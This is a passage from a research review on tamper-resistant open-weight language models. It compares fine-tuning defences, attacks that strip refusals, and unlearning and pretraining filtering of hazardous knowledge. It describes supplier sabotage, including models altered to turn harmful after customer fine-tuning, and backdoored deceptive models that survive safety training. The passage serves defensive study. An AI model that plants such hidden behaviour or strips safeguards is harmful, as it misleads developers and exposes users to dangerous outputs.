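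The defences were less uniformly weak than the count of 72 out of 72 suggests, because any increase counted and the smallest was only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness score at or below 0.069 throughout, although the defended model started with 42.5% accuracy on general tests, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. In other runs, the attack succeeded but also reduced the model's accuracy. Qwen3-8B with VAA ended with a harmfulness score of 0.241, but its accuracy had fallen from 45.5% to 25.5%.

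Zloczower and colleagues did not test TAR, SEAM or RepNoise. Wang and colleagues attacked SEAM for up to 50,000 steps at low learning rates, and its harmfulness score stayed below 10 out of 100. These results come from SEAM's designers and cover fewer conditions, but they are a reason not to assume SEAM would fail in the same way as the six.

### Can an attacker unlearn the defence?

A defence against fine-tuning is a learned property of the weights, as refusal is, so an attacker might be able to train it away. The attacker could target either the defence or the refusals it protects.

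Wang and colleagues tested a "reversal attack", which fine-tunes a SEAM model on harmful answers while trying to undo the opposition between the two gradients. The attack failed at all five strengths. The harmfulness score never rose above 8.2, and accuracy fell to about 25% in the three strongest versions. They think SEAM's training moves the model's weights into a region that is hard to leave in small steps.

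SEAM's designers also tried to protect the model's abilities by mixing ordinary examples into the attack, much as a retain loss does in unlearning. At most, this raised accuracy from 42.7% to 44.6% and the harmfulness score from 3.1 to 9.4. Both experiments are direct evidence that SEAM's trap is not trivial to remove. But the designers were testing their own defence, and the reversal attack tried to remove the defence and carry out harmful fine-tuning at the same time, so the two goals may have interfered with each other.

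Unlearning a defended model's refusals is a different attack from harmful fine-tuning. None of TamperBench's nine attacks unlearns refusals, and Zloczower and colleagues deliberately trained only on harmful answers, so the likely outcome has to be inferred from how each defence works.

Let g_r be the gradient of the loss on refusals. Gradient ascent on refusals changes the weights by +η g_r, so it changes the ordinary loss by about η (g_r · g_b). SEAM's objective does not control that product, so it does not guarantee that unlearning refusals would damage the model. Damage could still follow if suppressing refusals changes the weights in much the same way as learning to comply. SEAM still worked when Wang and colleagues added random noise to the attacker's gradient, so that gradient doesn't have to match exactly the one SEAM was trained against. However, random noise tends to average out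 over many steps, while a different objective would keep moving the weights in its own direction.

There is more reason to doubt TAR, because a two-stage attack left out of its training recovered much of the suppressed knowledge, even though that attack also fine-tuned the model on hazardous text. Unlearning refusals would differ even more from the attacks TAR simulates.

SDD might hold up better in theory. An SDD model gives irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so a forget set of refusals would have little effect. Unlearning the irrelevant answers instead would suppress the text that Chen and colleagues expect the model to need. But this prediction relies on their explanation of why SDD works, and the TamperBench results cast doubt on that explanation. The variant that refuses first would also give the attacker refusals to remove.

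How well RepNoise withstands the unlearning of refusals depends on how much harmful information its noise destroys. If little is left, a model that no longer refuses still couldn't give useful harmful answers, much like a model trained on data filtered of dangerous material. Harmful fine-tuning can't easily test whether the information is gone, because the attacker's examples may teach the model some of it again. Unlearning refusals would be a cleaner test because it supplies no harmful answers.

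### Protecting refusals against attacks without fine-tuning

A model that resists harmful fine-tuning can still be easy to misuse. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple attacks without fine-tuning also defeat TAR and SEAM, although TAR generally resists them better. They attribute the attacks' success to harmful knowledge that both defences leave in the model.

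Kuo and colleagues then added their own training objective, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates an attack during training, but this attack directly removes part of the internal state that produces refusals. The objective then makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model. A separate retain loss helps preserve the model's normal behaviour.

ART recovered part of the lost protection. The table gives the success rate of the editing attack on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters.

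| Defence | Without ART (%) | With ART (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 49 |
| SEAM | 80 | 64 |
| TAR | 76 | 55 |

Adding ART to TAR or SEAM did not simply combine their strengths, since the best single result came from ART alone. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART alone reduced the editing attack's success rate by 34 percentage points but did not protect against fine-tuning attacks. TAR and ART together did better overall, but 67.0% of editing attacks and 43.0% of fine-tuning attacks still succeeded.

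In the same experiment, Kuo and colleagues independently tested five defences against fine-tuning, including SEAM, RepNoise and Booster. TAR reduced the success of fine-tuning the most, by 26 points. SEAM therefore did much worse than in its designers' tests, where it stopped nearly all harmful responses. Some of the difference may come from how each group built and attacked the model.

Wang and colleagues also found that SEAM gave almost no protection against an editing attack, which succeeded 98% of the time. Further training on 500 more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%. Adding protection against a known attack seems easier than building a defence that covers attacks nobody has simulated.

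### The cost to ordinary ability

A defence that reduces a model's performance affects everyone who downloads the model, whether or not anyone attacks it. In the papers that introduced them, SEAM and SDD caused little or no measured drop in performance on Llama-2 models, but TAR caused a large drop even in its own paper's tests.

| Defence | Tested by | Model | Test | Undefended (%) | Defended (%) |
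|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Tamirisa and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU, without biosecurity-related subjects | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| TAR | Hossain and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro | about 45 | about 18 |
| TAR | Kuo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| SEAM | Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| SEAM | Kuo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 68.0 | 63.0 |
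| SDD | Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | 46.4 | 47.0 |

About 8 points of the drop that Hossain and colleagues measured came from answers in the wrong format. The rest came from wrong answers.

The loss of general accuracy depends partly on how much resistance a developer wants. Tamirisa and colleagues could have kept 62.5% accuracy on the general questions by giving the penalty for harm a quarter of its final weight. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions after attacks would then have averaged 39.9% instead of 35.2%. The weight they chose lowered general accuracy by nearly 8 points and biosecurity accuracy after attacks by less than 5.

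SEAM lowers accuracy more on some models than on others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell by 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B-chat and by 6.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Results also differ on whether SEAM makes a model too cautious. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced mistaken refusals of safe requests that sound dangerous from 24% to 16%, while Kuo and colleagues found that refusals of ordinary instructions rose from 0.1% to 2.6%. The tests used different kinds of request, so these findings could both be correct.

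People who adapt a model also need it to learn normally. Fine-tuning a TAR model on economics texts raised its accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy in biosecurity recovered by only 2 points. SEAM models learned several ordinary tasks about as well as undefended models did. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may leave well-meaning users with a worse model if their data happens to include material that TAR is meant to suppress.

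### Whether raising the cost is enough

Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR. They argue that it is still worth having because it increases the resources an attacker needs at the outset, and they present it as a supplement to other protections. Rosati and colleagues similarly define a successful defence as one that makes an attack take more training steps than the attacker has the resources to run.

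This standard is reasonable because an attacker who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need to download one, so no defence has to stop them. The extra work for other attackers is also not always small. In one of Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, an attack undid another form of protection in under 20 steps, while TAR withstood at least 500.

But 500 steps of fine-tuning still takes little compute. The longest attack that Zloczower and colleagues ran took 3,375 steps, a tiny fraction of the training that goes into a new model. They cite earlier research on attacks against other kinds of AI system, which advised that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

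If one attacker fine-tunes the model for harmful use and publishes the altered copy, others can download it without repeating the work. Making harmful fine-tuning harder therefore offers lasting protection only if it deters every attacker who would share the result.

The case for making safeguards harder to remove is stronger when people are not trying to remove them. A company may fine-tune a model on customer records without noticing that a few contain harmful material, and it has no reason to search for the settings that do the most damage. TamperBench's weak attack resembles this case, and tuned defences sometimes helped a great deal against it. A developer worried mainly about accidents could find a defence worth using if it has little effect on the model's ordinary abilities, even though a determined attacker would defeat it. TAR is harder to justify for this purpose because it weakens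 those abilities so much.

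## Altering a model so that later fine-tuning goes wrong

A supplier could alter a model before publishing it so that later safety training fails, ordinary fine-tuning gives poor results, or a hidden harmful behaviour appears only after someone fine-tunes the model. Developers might not suspect the supplier, because they usually assume that any change in a downloaded model's behaviour during fine-tuning comes from their own data.

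Researchers have built language models with hidden behaviour of this kind, but without using unlearning. No one seems to have published a case of using unlearning, or a fine-tuning defence repurposed as an attack, to stop safety training from working. That part of the threat is inferred from related experiments.

### What unlearning could contribute

Unlearning can remove a model's refusals, but the next developer may be able to train them back in. This retraining would probably start quickly, because ordinary training makes the largest updates when the target tokens are very unlikely, and unlearning makes the opening words of a refusal very unlikely. Damage deeper in the model could still slow the retraining. A supplier who wanted to keep refusals from returning would probably need to train for that directly, because ordinary unlearning objectives don't measure the effects of further training.

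Unlearning could also make ordinary fine-tuning perform badly, because gradient ascent can ruin a model's general abilities. This would be a poor method of sabotage, since a developer who ran a few routine tests before fine-tuning would see the damage and choose another model.

Unlearning is more likely to help a supplier hide something. Łucki and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning on harmless examples can bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge. A supplier could therefore publish a model that does badly on tests of dangerous knowledge but regains that knowledge when someone adapts it for another purpose. An honest supplier could do the same by accident. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also showed in *Forgetting to Forget* that a model can appear to have unlearned something and still produce it when a hidden trigger is present.

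### Harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Watch your steps*. They simulated a customer's harmless fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the model behaved normally until it was fine-tuned, then became harmful. They did not need to know what data the customer would use. Their method resembles TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, but has the opposite goal.

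They altered LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct in this way, then fine-tuned both the altered and the ordinary version on four harmless datasets. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model (%) | Altered model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| Programming | 42.7 | 89.9 |
| Mathematics | 24.2 | 94.7 |
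| Medical questions | 22.5 | 92.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the altered model looked slightly safer than the original. Fine-tuning also made the original model less safe, so the supplier's change does not account for all of the altered model's loss of safety. After fine-tuning on programming data, the two versions differed by about 47 percentage points, and after fine-tuning on mathematics, by about 70.

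The alteration lowered the model's score from 56.7% to 42.7% on a programming test and from 68.5% to 56.4% on a mathematics test, but barely changed its general knowledge. A developer who compared these scores with the original model's would have had some reason for suspicion.

The same method can also make ordinary fine-tuning produce poor results. Gloaguen and colleagues altered a smaller LLaMA model so that it would refuse harmless requests after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it refused 25.2% of them, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary model. Fine-tuning on general instructions did not trigger the refusals, probably because that data trains a model to answer.

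Gloaguen and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether their attack was robust to the customer's choices, although they describe it as robust. They used a version that inserted a company's name into responses. With the standard training settings, the name appeared in 12.7% to 43.6% of responses, depending on the dataset. They then changed one setting at a time, which gave 27 further averages. Only 6 of these were above 10%, and 16 were above 2%, so a supplier could not rely on the attack working against a particular customer.

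The supplier may not need to, however. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that this kind of attack is serious if it affects a reasonable share of the people who download the model. A method too brittle to serve as a fine-tuning defence could therefore still work as an attack, because a defence has to withstand an attacker who can keep trying different settings until one defeats it.

All the models in these experiments had 3 billion parameters or fewer, because the method takes more computation than normal fine-tuning. Nobody knows yet how well it would work on larger language models. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) lists several earlier attacks on image models that also stay dormant until fine-tuning.

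### Planted behaviour that survives safety training

Other kinds of tampering can produce behaviour that safety training fails to remove. In a 2024 experiment described in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively when a prompt contained a certain trigger. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training on hostile prompts. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites research on malicious examples planted in pretraining data. Their effects, which included complying with harmful requests, could survive later training even when the examples made up at most 0.1% of the data.

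These are the best reasons to think that a supplier could make safety training fail. But the researchers planted the behaviour with training examples, not with unlearning, and Hubinger's models needed a trigger to show it. Teaching a model one hidden exception also has a narrower effect than making it unable to learn refusals.

Planted behaviour does not always last. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning could weaken it. Li and colleagues found that attacks which edit a model's weights directly had less effect on modern open-weight models than on the earlier models they were designed for.

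### Turning a defence around

A fine-tuning defence is designed to make one kind of training fail. The mathematics does not require that training to be harmful, so the same method could in principle prevent a harmful model from being made safe.

The clearest example is non-fine-tunable learning, which Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SOPHON*. The aim is to keep a model good at its original task while making it at least as hard to fine-tune for a restricted task as it would be to train a new model from scratch. SOPHON minimises

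L = −A + μB

where A is the average loss on the restricted task after simulated fine-tuning, B is the average loss on the original task, and μ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, training pushes A up and B down. The model then does badly on the restricted task even after someone has tried to teach it.

Whoever runs this training chooses what to restrict. Deng and colleagues wanted to restrict uses such as inferring a person's sexual orientation or generating violent images, but a hostile supplier could try to restrict safe responses instead. SEAM and Chen and colleagues' SDD aim to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model, and a hostile supplier could likewise try to make safety fine-tuning ruin it.

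SOPHON worked very well on image classifiers. In one test, the restricted task was to sort small images into ten categories. A normal pretrained classifier reached 84.9% accuracy after fine-tuning, and one trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The SOPHON classifier reached only 14.3%, where random guessing would give 10%. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%.

This success probably would not carry over to blocking safety training in a language model. Deng and colleagues tested only image classification and image generation, and they say it is unclear how far their results generalise. Their original and restricted tasks also used separate sets of images. Safety training and ordinary instruction tuning are much more alike, since both teach a model to respond fluently to requests. A supplier would have to block one without disrupting the other, or customers would notice that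 the model could not learn anything.

Hossain and colleagues overcame the defences against fine-tuning in every protected model they tested, which is another reason to doubt that this kind of attack would work. If a hostile version of those defences had the same weaknesses, a determined developer could probably get past it by training for longer or with different settings.

But a developer who adopts a sabotaged model might not be determined. People who attack a defence know that it is there and expect to make several attempts, whereas this developer has no warning and may run one standard round of safety training and assume that it worked. However, a developer who discovers the sabotage can usually download a clean copy of the original model, while someone whom SOPHON prevents from misusing a model may have to train another from scratch. The sabotage would therefore mainly harm developers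 who never test the result of their safety training.

### How well safety returns when nobody blocks it

Restoring safety can be difficult even when nobody has tried to prevent it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six fine-tuning methods, first for removing safety and then for restoring it. Four train on example answers, and the other two, DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

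Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the safety training from Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to repair only Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Three automated classifiers voted on whether the responses to 1,900 unsafe questions were unsafe.

ORPO was the most effective method for removing safety, and the only one that worked well on Gemma 2. DPO was generally the best at restoring it, but not on Llama models whose safety had been removed with two of the example-based methods. DPO also noticeably lowered Llama's performance on ordinary tasks. On these results, developers cannot rely on a single repair method, especially as they may not know how a supplier altered the model.

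Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training data. An attacker's data contrasts specific harmful answers with similar-sounding refusals, so imitating the answers works well, and ORPO includes a loss that rewards imitation. Safe responses are more varied, so a model may learn less from copying their wording than from comparing two responses to learn which is safer, as it does in DPO. This is plausible, but their direct evidence is limited to how Gemma 2 processed a single harmful question after different attacks. They did not test the explanation for repairs.

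Repair training sometimes made a model less safe. Five of the six methods for removing safety had left Gemma 2 fairly safe, and three of the repair methods then made those versions less so. Razin and colleagues similarly found that DPO training meant to strengthen refusals weakened them. A developer should therefore check whether a model needs repair before attempting it.

Zhang and colleagues also removed and restored Llama 3.1's safety five times, using ORPO for both. The attacks and repairs tended to become less effective with each round, and performance on ordinary tasks declined modestly. This is the closest measured result to Barez and colleagues' conjecture that repeated unlearning and retraining could make a model resist later changes. However, the experiment used fine-tuning rather than unlearning, and the repairs still worked well overall, so the resistance was far too weak to stop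 anyone from retraining the model.

### When restored safety does not last

A repaired model can pass a safety test and then lose its safety the next time someone fine-tunes it. In one example from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusals by editing the model directly. They then restored its safety using probes, which are small classifiers that detect harmful content in a model's activations. Training moved the activations away from what the probes classified as harmful, and the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed.

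One of the restored models seemed safe at first, scoring 0.09 for harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale, slightly below the ordinary safety-trained model's 0.11. After the researchers fine-tuned both on 400 harmless conversations, the restored model scored 0.83 and the ordinary model scored 0.12. Three other restored models also became unsafe, including one whose score rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

The researchers suggest that further fine-tuning may have overridden the repair, which was a fairly small update merged into an underlying model that still lacked refusals. They did not test this explanation.

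The experiment can't show whether the fragility came from removing the refusals or from the unusual way of restoring safety. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to also fine-tune a version of the edited model that had been given conventional safety training. The restored models rarely refused anything, and instead often treated a harmful request as if it meant something innocent or produced broken text. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations trains a model to answer directly and coherently, which might undo those habits more easily than it would undo refusals.

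The restored model was more robust than the ordinary model in some respects. When the researchers tried to edit out its refusals again, its harmfulness score rose by only 0.04, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary model. When at least a fifth of the fine-tuning conversations were harmful, both models became unsafe, but the restored one was somewhat less harmful. Anyone who tested it only against deliberate attacks would have thought it very robust.

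Nobody appears to have repeated this test on a model that lost its refusals through unlearning. The result is still a warning for developers who repair a model and pass it on, because the next user may undo the repair without using any harmful data.

### What a downstream developer can check

The simplest precaution is to check where a model came from. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) points out that an attacker could claim to host a copy of a standard model, or to offer one specialised for a particular field. Downloading from the original developer's own page avoids the fake copies. Adapters need the same care. According to *The 'Sure' Trap*, a malicious adapter can keep its hidden behaviour after a user merges it with harmless ones.

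A developer can then check that the file is intact by computing its cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. If the code matches the one the original developer published, nobody has altered the file since. A match does not show that the original was safe, and the check is useless if the code used for comparison comes from the same untrusted supplier as the file.

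Safety tests before fine-tuning show whether the model already complies with harmful requests and provide a baseline for later tests. Tests of ordinary ability also help, because an unexplained gap from the original model's scores may be a sign of tampering.

These tests would not have exposed the harmful behaviour that Gloaguen and colleagues planted, so the researchers recommend testing again after fine-tuning. In their experiments the behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run could reveal it. They also suggest trying to bring out hidden behaviour before any fine-tuning by adding small random changes to the weights or storing them at lower precision, which takes less compute.

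Harmless fine-tuning can weaken even an unaltered model's refusals, so a rise in harmful responses does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. To check, a developer can fine-tune a trusted copy of the original on the same data and compare the two. In the programming example, the altered model answered 89.9% of harmful requests and the ordinary one 42.7%. Both need further safety training before release, but only the gap between them suggests that the supplier tampered with the model.

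Behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger can still escape all of these tests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) aims to test a method for finding such behaviour on suspect models from several families, including some trained to evade detection. Until such methods are reliable, the better protection against hidden triggers is knowing where a model came from. Repeating the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning is more useful against fragile repairs.

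## Removing dangerous knowledge and other protections before release

Most defences against harmful fine-tuning leave a model's dangerous knowledge in place and try to keep an attacker from reaching it. A developer can instead try to release a model without that knowledge. An attacker would then gain much less by removing the model's refusals, because the model would still lack the information needed to answer dangerous requests.

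Based on Dombrowski and colleagues' estimate, if a fully stripped model's accuracy on hazardous questions were 30% instead of 85%, its effective dangerous capability would be roughly 0.29 instead of 0.81. Most of the 0.29 would come from lucky guesses.

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data or make the model unlearn it afterwards. Unlearning takes far less computation and works on a finished model, so a developer can use it to respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after pretraining must train again or use another method. But filtering prevents the model from ever forming the knowledge, whereas unlearning may only suppress it.

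### Leaving the material out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, then used the WMDP biology questions to measure how much of this knowledge their models retained. To find the text, they used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. About 8% of the training documents matched. The stricter filter removed every match. A weaker version used a small classifier to review the matches from the final stage of pretraining, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

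O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests outside biology. They scored no better than chance on a version of the hazardous biology questions that hid the list of possible answers.

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defences developers add after pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations related to dangerous topics, soon stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text, while the filtered models' scores stayed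 the same.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number. They think good data is the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it would take to build an effective dataset.

### What filtering cannot prevent

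A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 hazardous biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstracts. A search tool could supply information in the same way, so filtering offers less protection where the dangerous material is easy to find.

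Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out generally harmful text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. If so, filtering can limit what a model can explain once its refusals are removed, but does little to prevent their removal.

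The experiments covered one subject and one size of model, without instruction tuning. They also relied on multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether a model could guide someone through a practical task.

### Whether resistance depends on how the weights are scaled

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged the *Deep Ignorance* results in October with *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the filtered models' apparent resistance depends on how their weights happen to be scaled.

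Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights. The output is 6 if the weights are 2 and 3, and also if they are 20 and 0.3. The two versions behave identically until someone trains them. A training step to raise the output moves each weight in proportion to the other. With a step size of 0.01, the first pair becomes 2.03 and 3.02, which gives an output of about 6.13. The second pair becomes 20.003 and 0.5, which gives about 10. The second version's output rises about 30 times as much as the first's.

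Language models contain many groups of weights that a person can rescale, multiplying one and dividing another, without changing any of the model's answers. This rescaling may make later training faster or slower, but the amount of information in the model stays the same. Rosati and colleagues therefore conclude that removing information cannot, by itself, guarantee slow relearning.

They also give an extreme example in which the input x is always 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs w × x. When w is 0, the model always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the answer. Yet one training step can change w to 1 and make every answer correct.

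Rosati and colleagues tested the argument on the original *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned the models on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and tested them on 100 others. The table shows the median number of updates before a model answered 60% of the training questions correctly, and its average final accuracy on the test questions.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on test questions (%) |
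|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scaling | 125 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, original scaling | 150 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 54.0 |

Rescaling made the unfiltered model slower to recover than the filtered one, without removing any knowledge from it. It also made the filtered model learn the training questions as quickly as the original unfiltered model did. A developer therefore can't treat slow recovery as proof that the knowledge is missing. Slowing a model this way is also a poor defence, because an attacker can scale the weights back.

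Rosati and colleagues say that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once scaling is taken into account. Elsewhere they say their result limits guarantees about filtering, not its usefulness, and this second claim fits the evidence better. Their attack lasted 293 updates and used quiz questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on scientific text. Each result in the table comes from only three runs, and with 100 test questions, a gap of several points could easily be chance.

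The comparison is also incomplete because the researchers tried to speed up only the filtered model. A determined attacker would look for the fastest scaling of whichever model they had, and an unfiltered model scaled for speed might have kept its lead.

The critique leaves the main reason for filtering intact. Rescaling does not change a model's answers, so it can't supply missing facts, and an attacker still has to find suitable data and train on it. The critique weakens only the claim that this training would take a long time.

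### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Ordinary unlearning is much easier to reverse. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the suppressed knowledge with ten examples that contained none of the hazardous material. Deeb and Roger (2024) similarly found that training a model on one set of facts brought back a separate set that it had supposedly forgotten. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) discusses their experiment at length.

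Sondej and Yang think this happens because unlearning mostly damages general concepts. Unlearning could make a model less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by removing that fact, for example, or by weakening the general concept of a capital. When they unlearned the fact about Paris, the same change affected the model's recall of Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. An attacker can repair a general concept by training the model on any text that uses it, which also brings back the forgotten facts.

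Sondej and Yang found support for this explanation in 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. They noted how much each model had forgotten when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. The attacks generally reversed only the forgetting that came after that point. They chose the threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models, but the result suggests that an unlearning method that visibly harms ordinary performance is likely to be easy to undo.

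Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest a different explanation in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, which is that unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Retraining on any part of that set would then remove the mechanism and restore the rest. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could have both damaged concepts and a shared suppression mechanism.

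Rescaling a model's weights affects this kind of recovery too. Rosati and colleagues removed a small language model's ability to classify certain news articles. In their only comparison, the model took 280 steps to recover that ability, but only 25 after they rescaled its weights.

### Unlearning that is harder to reverse

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, is designed to leave general concepts intact. An ordinary weight update combines the activations entering a layer with the gradients coming back to it. In each layer it targets, CIR removes the patterns in both that recur across many training texts, then calculates the update from what remains. In the Paris example, what remains should be less about capitals in general and more about this particular fact.

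They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with biology and computer security questions from WMDP, then attacked the model by training it on other facts from the same subjects. After the attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best older method on biology and 30 times on security. CIR raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.1%, while the researchers let the older methods raise it by up to 3%. The multiples are large partly because the older methods had little lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the best older method's lasting reduction on biology must have been 1.25 points at most.

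The final tests used only 112 questions on biology and 165 on security. Sondej and Yang say that a real defence would have to remove orders of magnitude more facts, and that experts would first have to write them down, which is itself a security risk. They designed CIR to remove knowledge, and it may not remove a tendency such as deceptiveness, because that could depend on patterns common in ordinary text, which CIR would leave untouched.

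Layered unlearning tries to suppress knowledge through several mechanisms rather than one. Qian and colleagues divide the forget set into groups, such as A, B and C. They first make the model forget A while retaining B and C, then forget A and B while retaining C, and finally forget all three. If this creates a separate mechanism at each stage, an attacker who retrains the model on C should remove only the last one, leaving A and B suppressed.

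The table gives the results for hazardous questions when they applied this procedure to the unlearning method RMU. Guessing would score 25%.

| Attacker retrains on | Form of the attacker's data | Tested on | Ordinary RMU (%) | Layered RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Quiz questions | A | 43 | 26 |
| C | Raw text | A | 50 | 36 |
| A | Quiz questions | C | 45 | 50 |
| A | Raw text | C | 49 | 54 |

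The layers protected A from an attacker who had C, but made C slightly easier to recover for an attacker who had A. A developer could put the most dangerous material in the first group, but this gives no protection if the attacker already has some of it. Raw text also weakened the protection considerably. Qian and colleagues warn that each stage needs careful tuning, and that the number of pairs of groups the model must distinguish grows quickly, from 3 for three groups to 45 for ten.

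### Storing removable knowledge separately

Knowledge is easier to remove if a model stores it in a known place. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) arranges this during pretraining. Some of the model's neurons, or computing units, are active for every document. Each source of documents also has its own small set, drawn from a large pool. The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from every other source, so facts that appear in only one source tend to settle in that source's own neurons. Switching those neurons off removes the facts.

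In one test, Ghosal and colleagues treated the Harry Potter books as a source and then switched off the neurons assigned to them. When they fine-tuned the model on part of the books, it relearned the rest at about the same rate as a model that had never seen the books. Fine-tuning took no more than 10 steps to reverse ordinary unlearning with NPO. On general tasks, the model with this design averaged 56.0% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for a standard model.

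Switching neurons off would not protect an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it can switch them back on. The developer would have to erase the neurons before release. Ghosal and colleagues say this is possible, but they only tested switching them off.

Erasing the neurons used for dangerous material could be difficult if the material comes from many sources. Another test treated about 6 million Wikipedia articles as separate sources. Each article used 100 neurons, chosen at random from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, so different articles shared some neurons. Erasing the neurons for one article would remove 1.25% of the pool, but erasing those for 100 articles would remove about 72%, along with much of what the model had learned from other articles.

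Assigning all the dangerous material to one source, as with the Harry Potter books, would be better. But the developer would have to identify that material before pretraining, which is also the hard part of filtering. The advantage over filtering is that the developer could keep a complete version for trusted users and publish one with the neurons erased. Ghosal and colleagues have tested only models with 1 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved hazardous knowledge.

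### Blocking future learning

A developer may also want to stop a model from learning something it doesn't yet know. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by weakening the training signal in the parts of the model that would learn it.

They first train a disposable copy on examples of the forbidden subject and record which internal gates become more active. A gate controls how much of a signal passes through part of a layer. They then return to the original model and push the inputs of those gates far below zero. The gradient through a gate is proportional to the slope of its response curve, which is 0.5 when the input is 0 but only about 0.0004 in size when the input is −10. A gate at −10 would therefore learn very slowly. The training objective is

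L = L_suppress + λ₁ L_seal + λ₂ L_retain

where L_seal penalises gates whose inputs are above a chosen negative threshold. L_suppress makes forbidden answers less likely, L_retain preserves ordinary behaviour, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

The method assumes that the developer has examples similar to those the attacker will use, and that the attacker's training relies on the same gates. In the main test on hazardous knowledge, after fine-tuning, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 65.4% for an undefended model. On the computer security questions, they scored 30.2% and 43.8%.

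The gain over older methods was small. After the same attack, an RMU model scored 34.8% in biology, 0.7 points more than the newer method. The attack lasted just 150 updates and may have been too weak to distinguish good defences from bad, since Łucki and colleagues had undone most of RMU's protection with ten examples.

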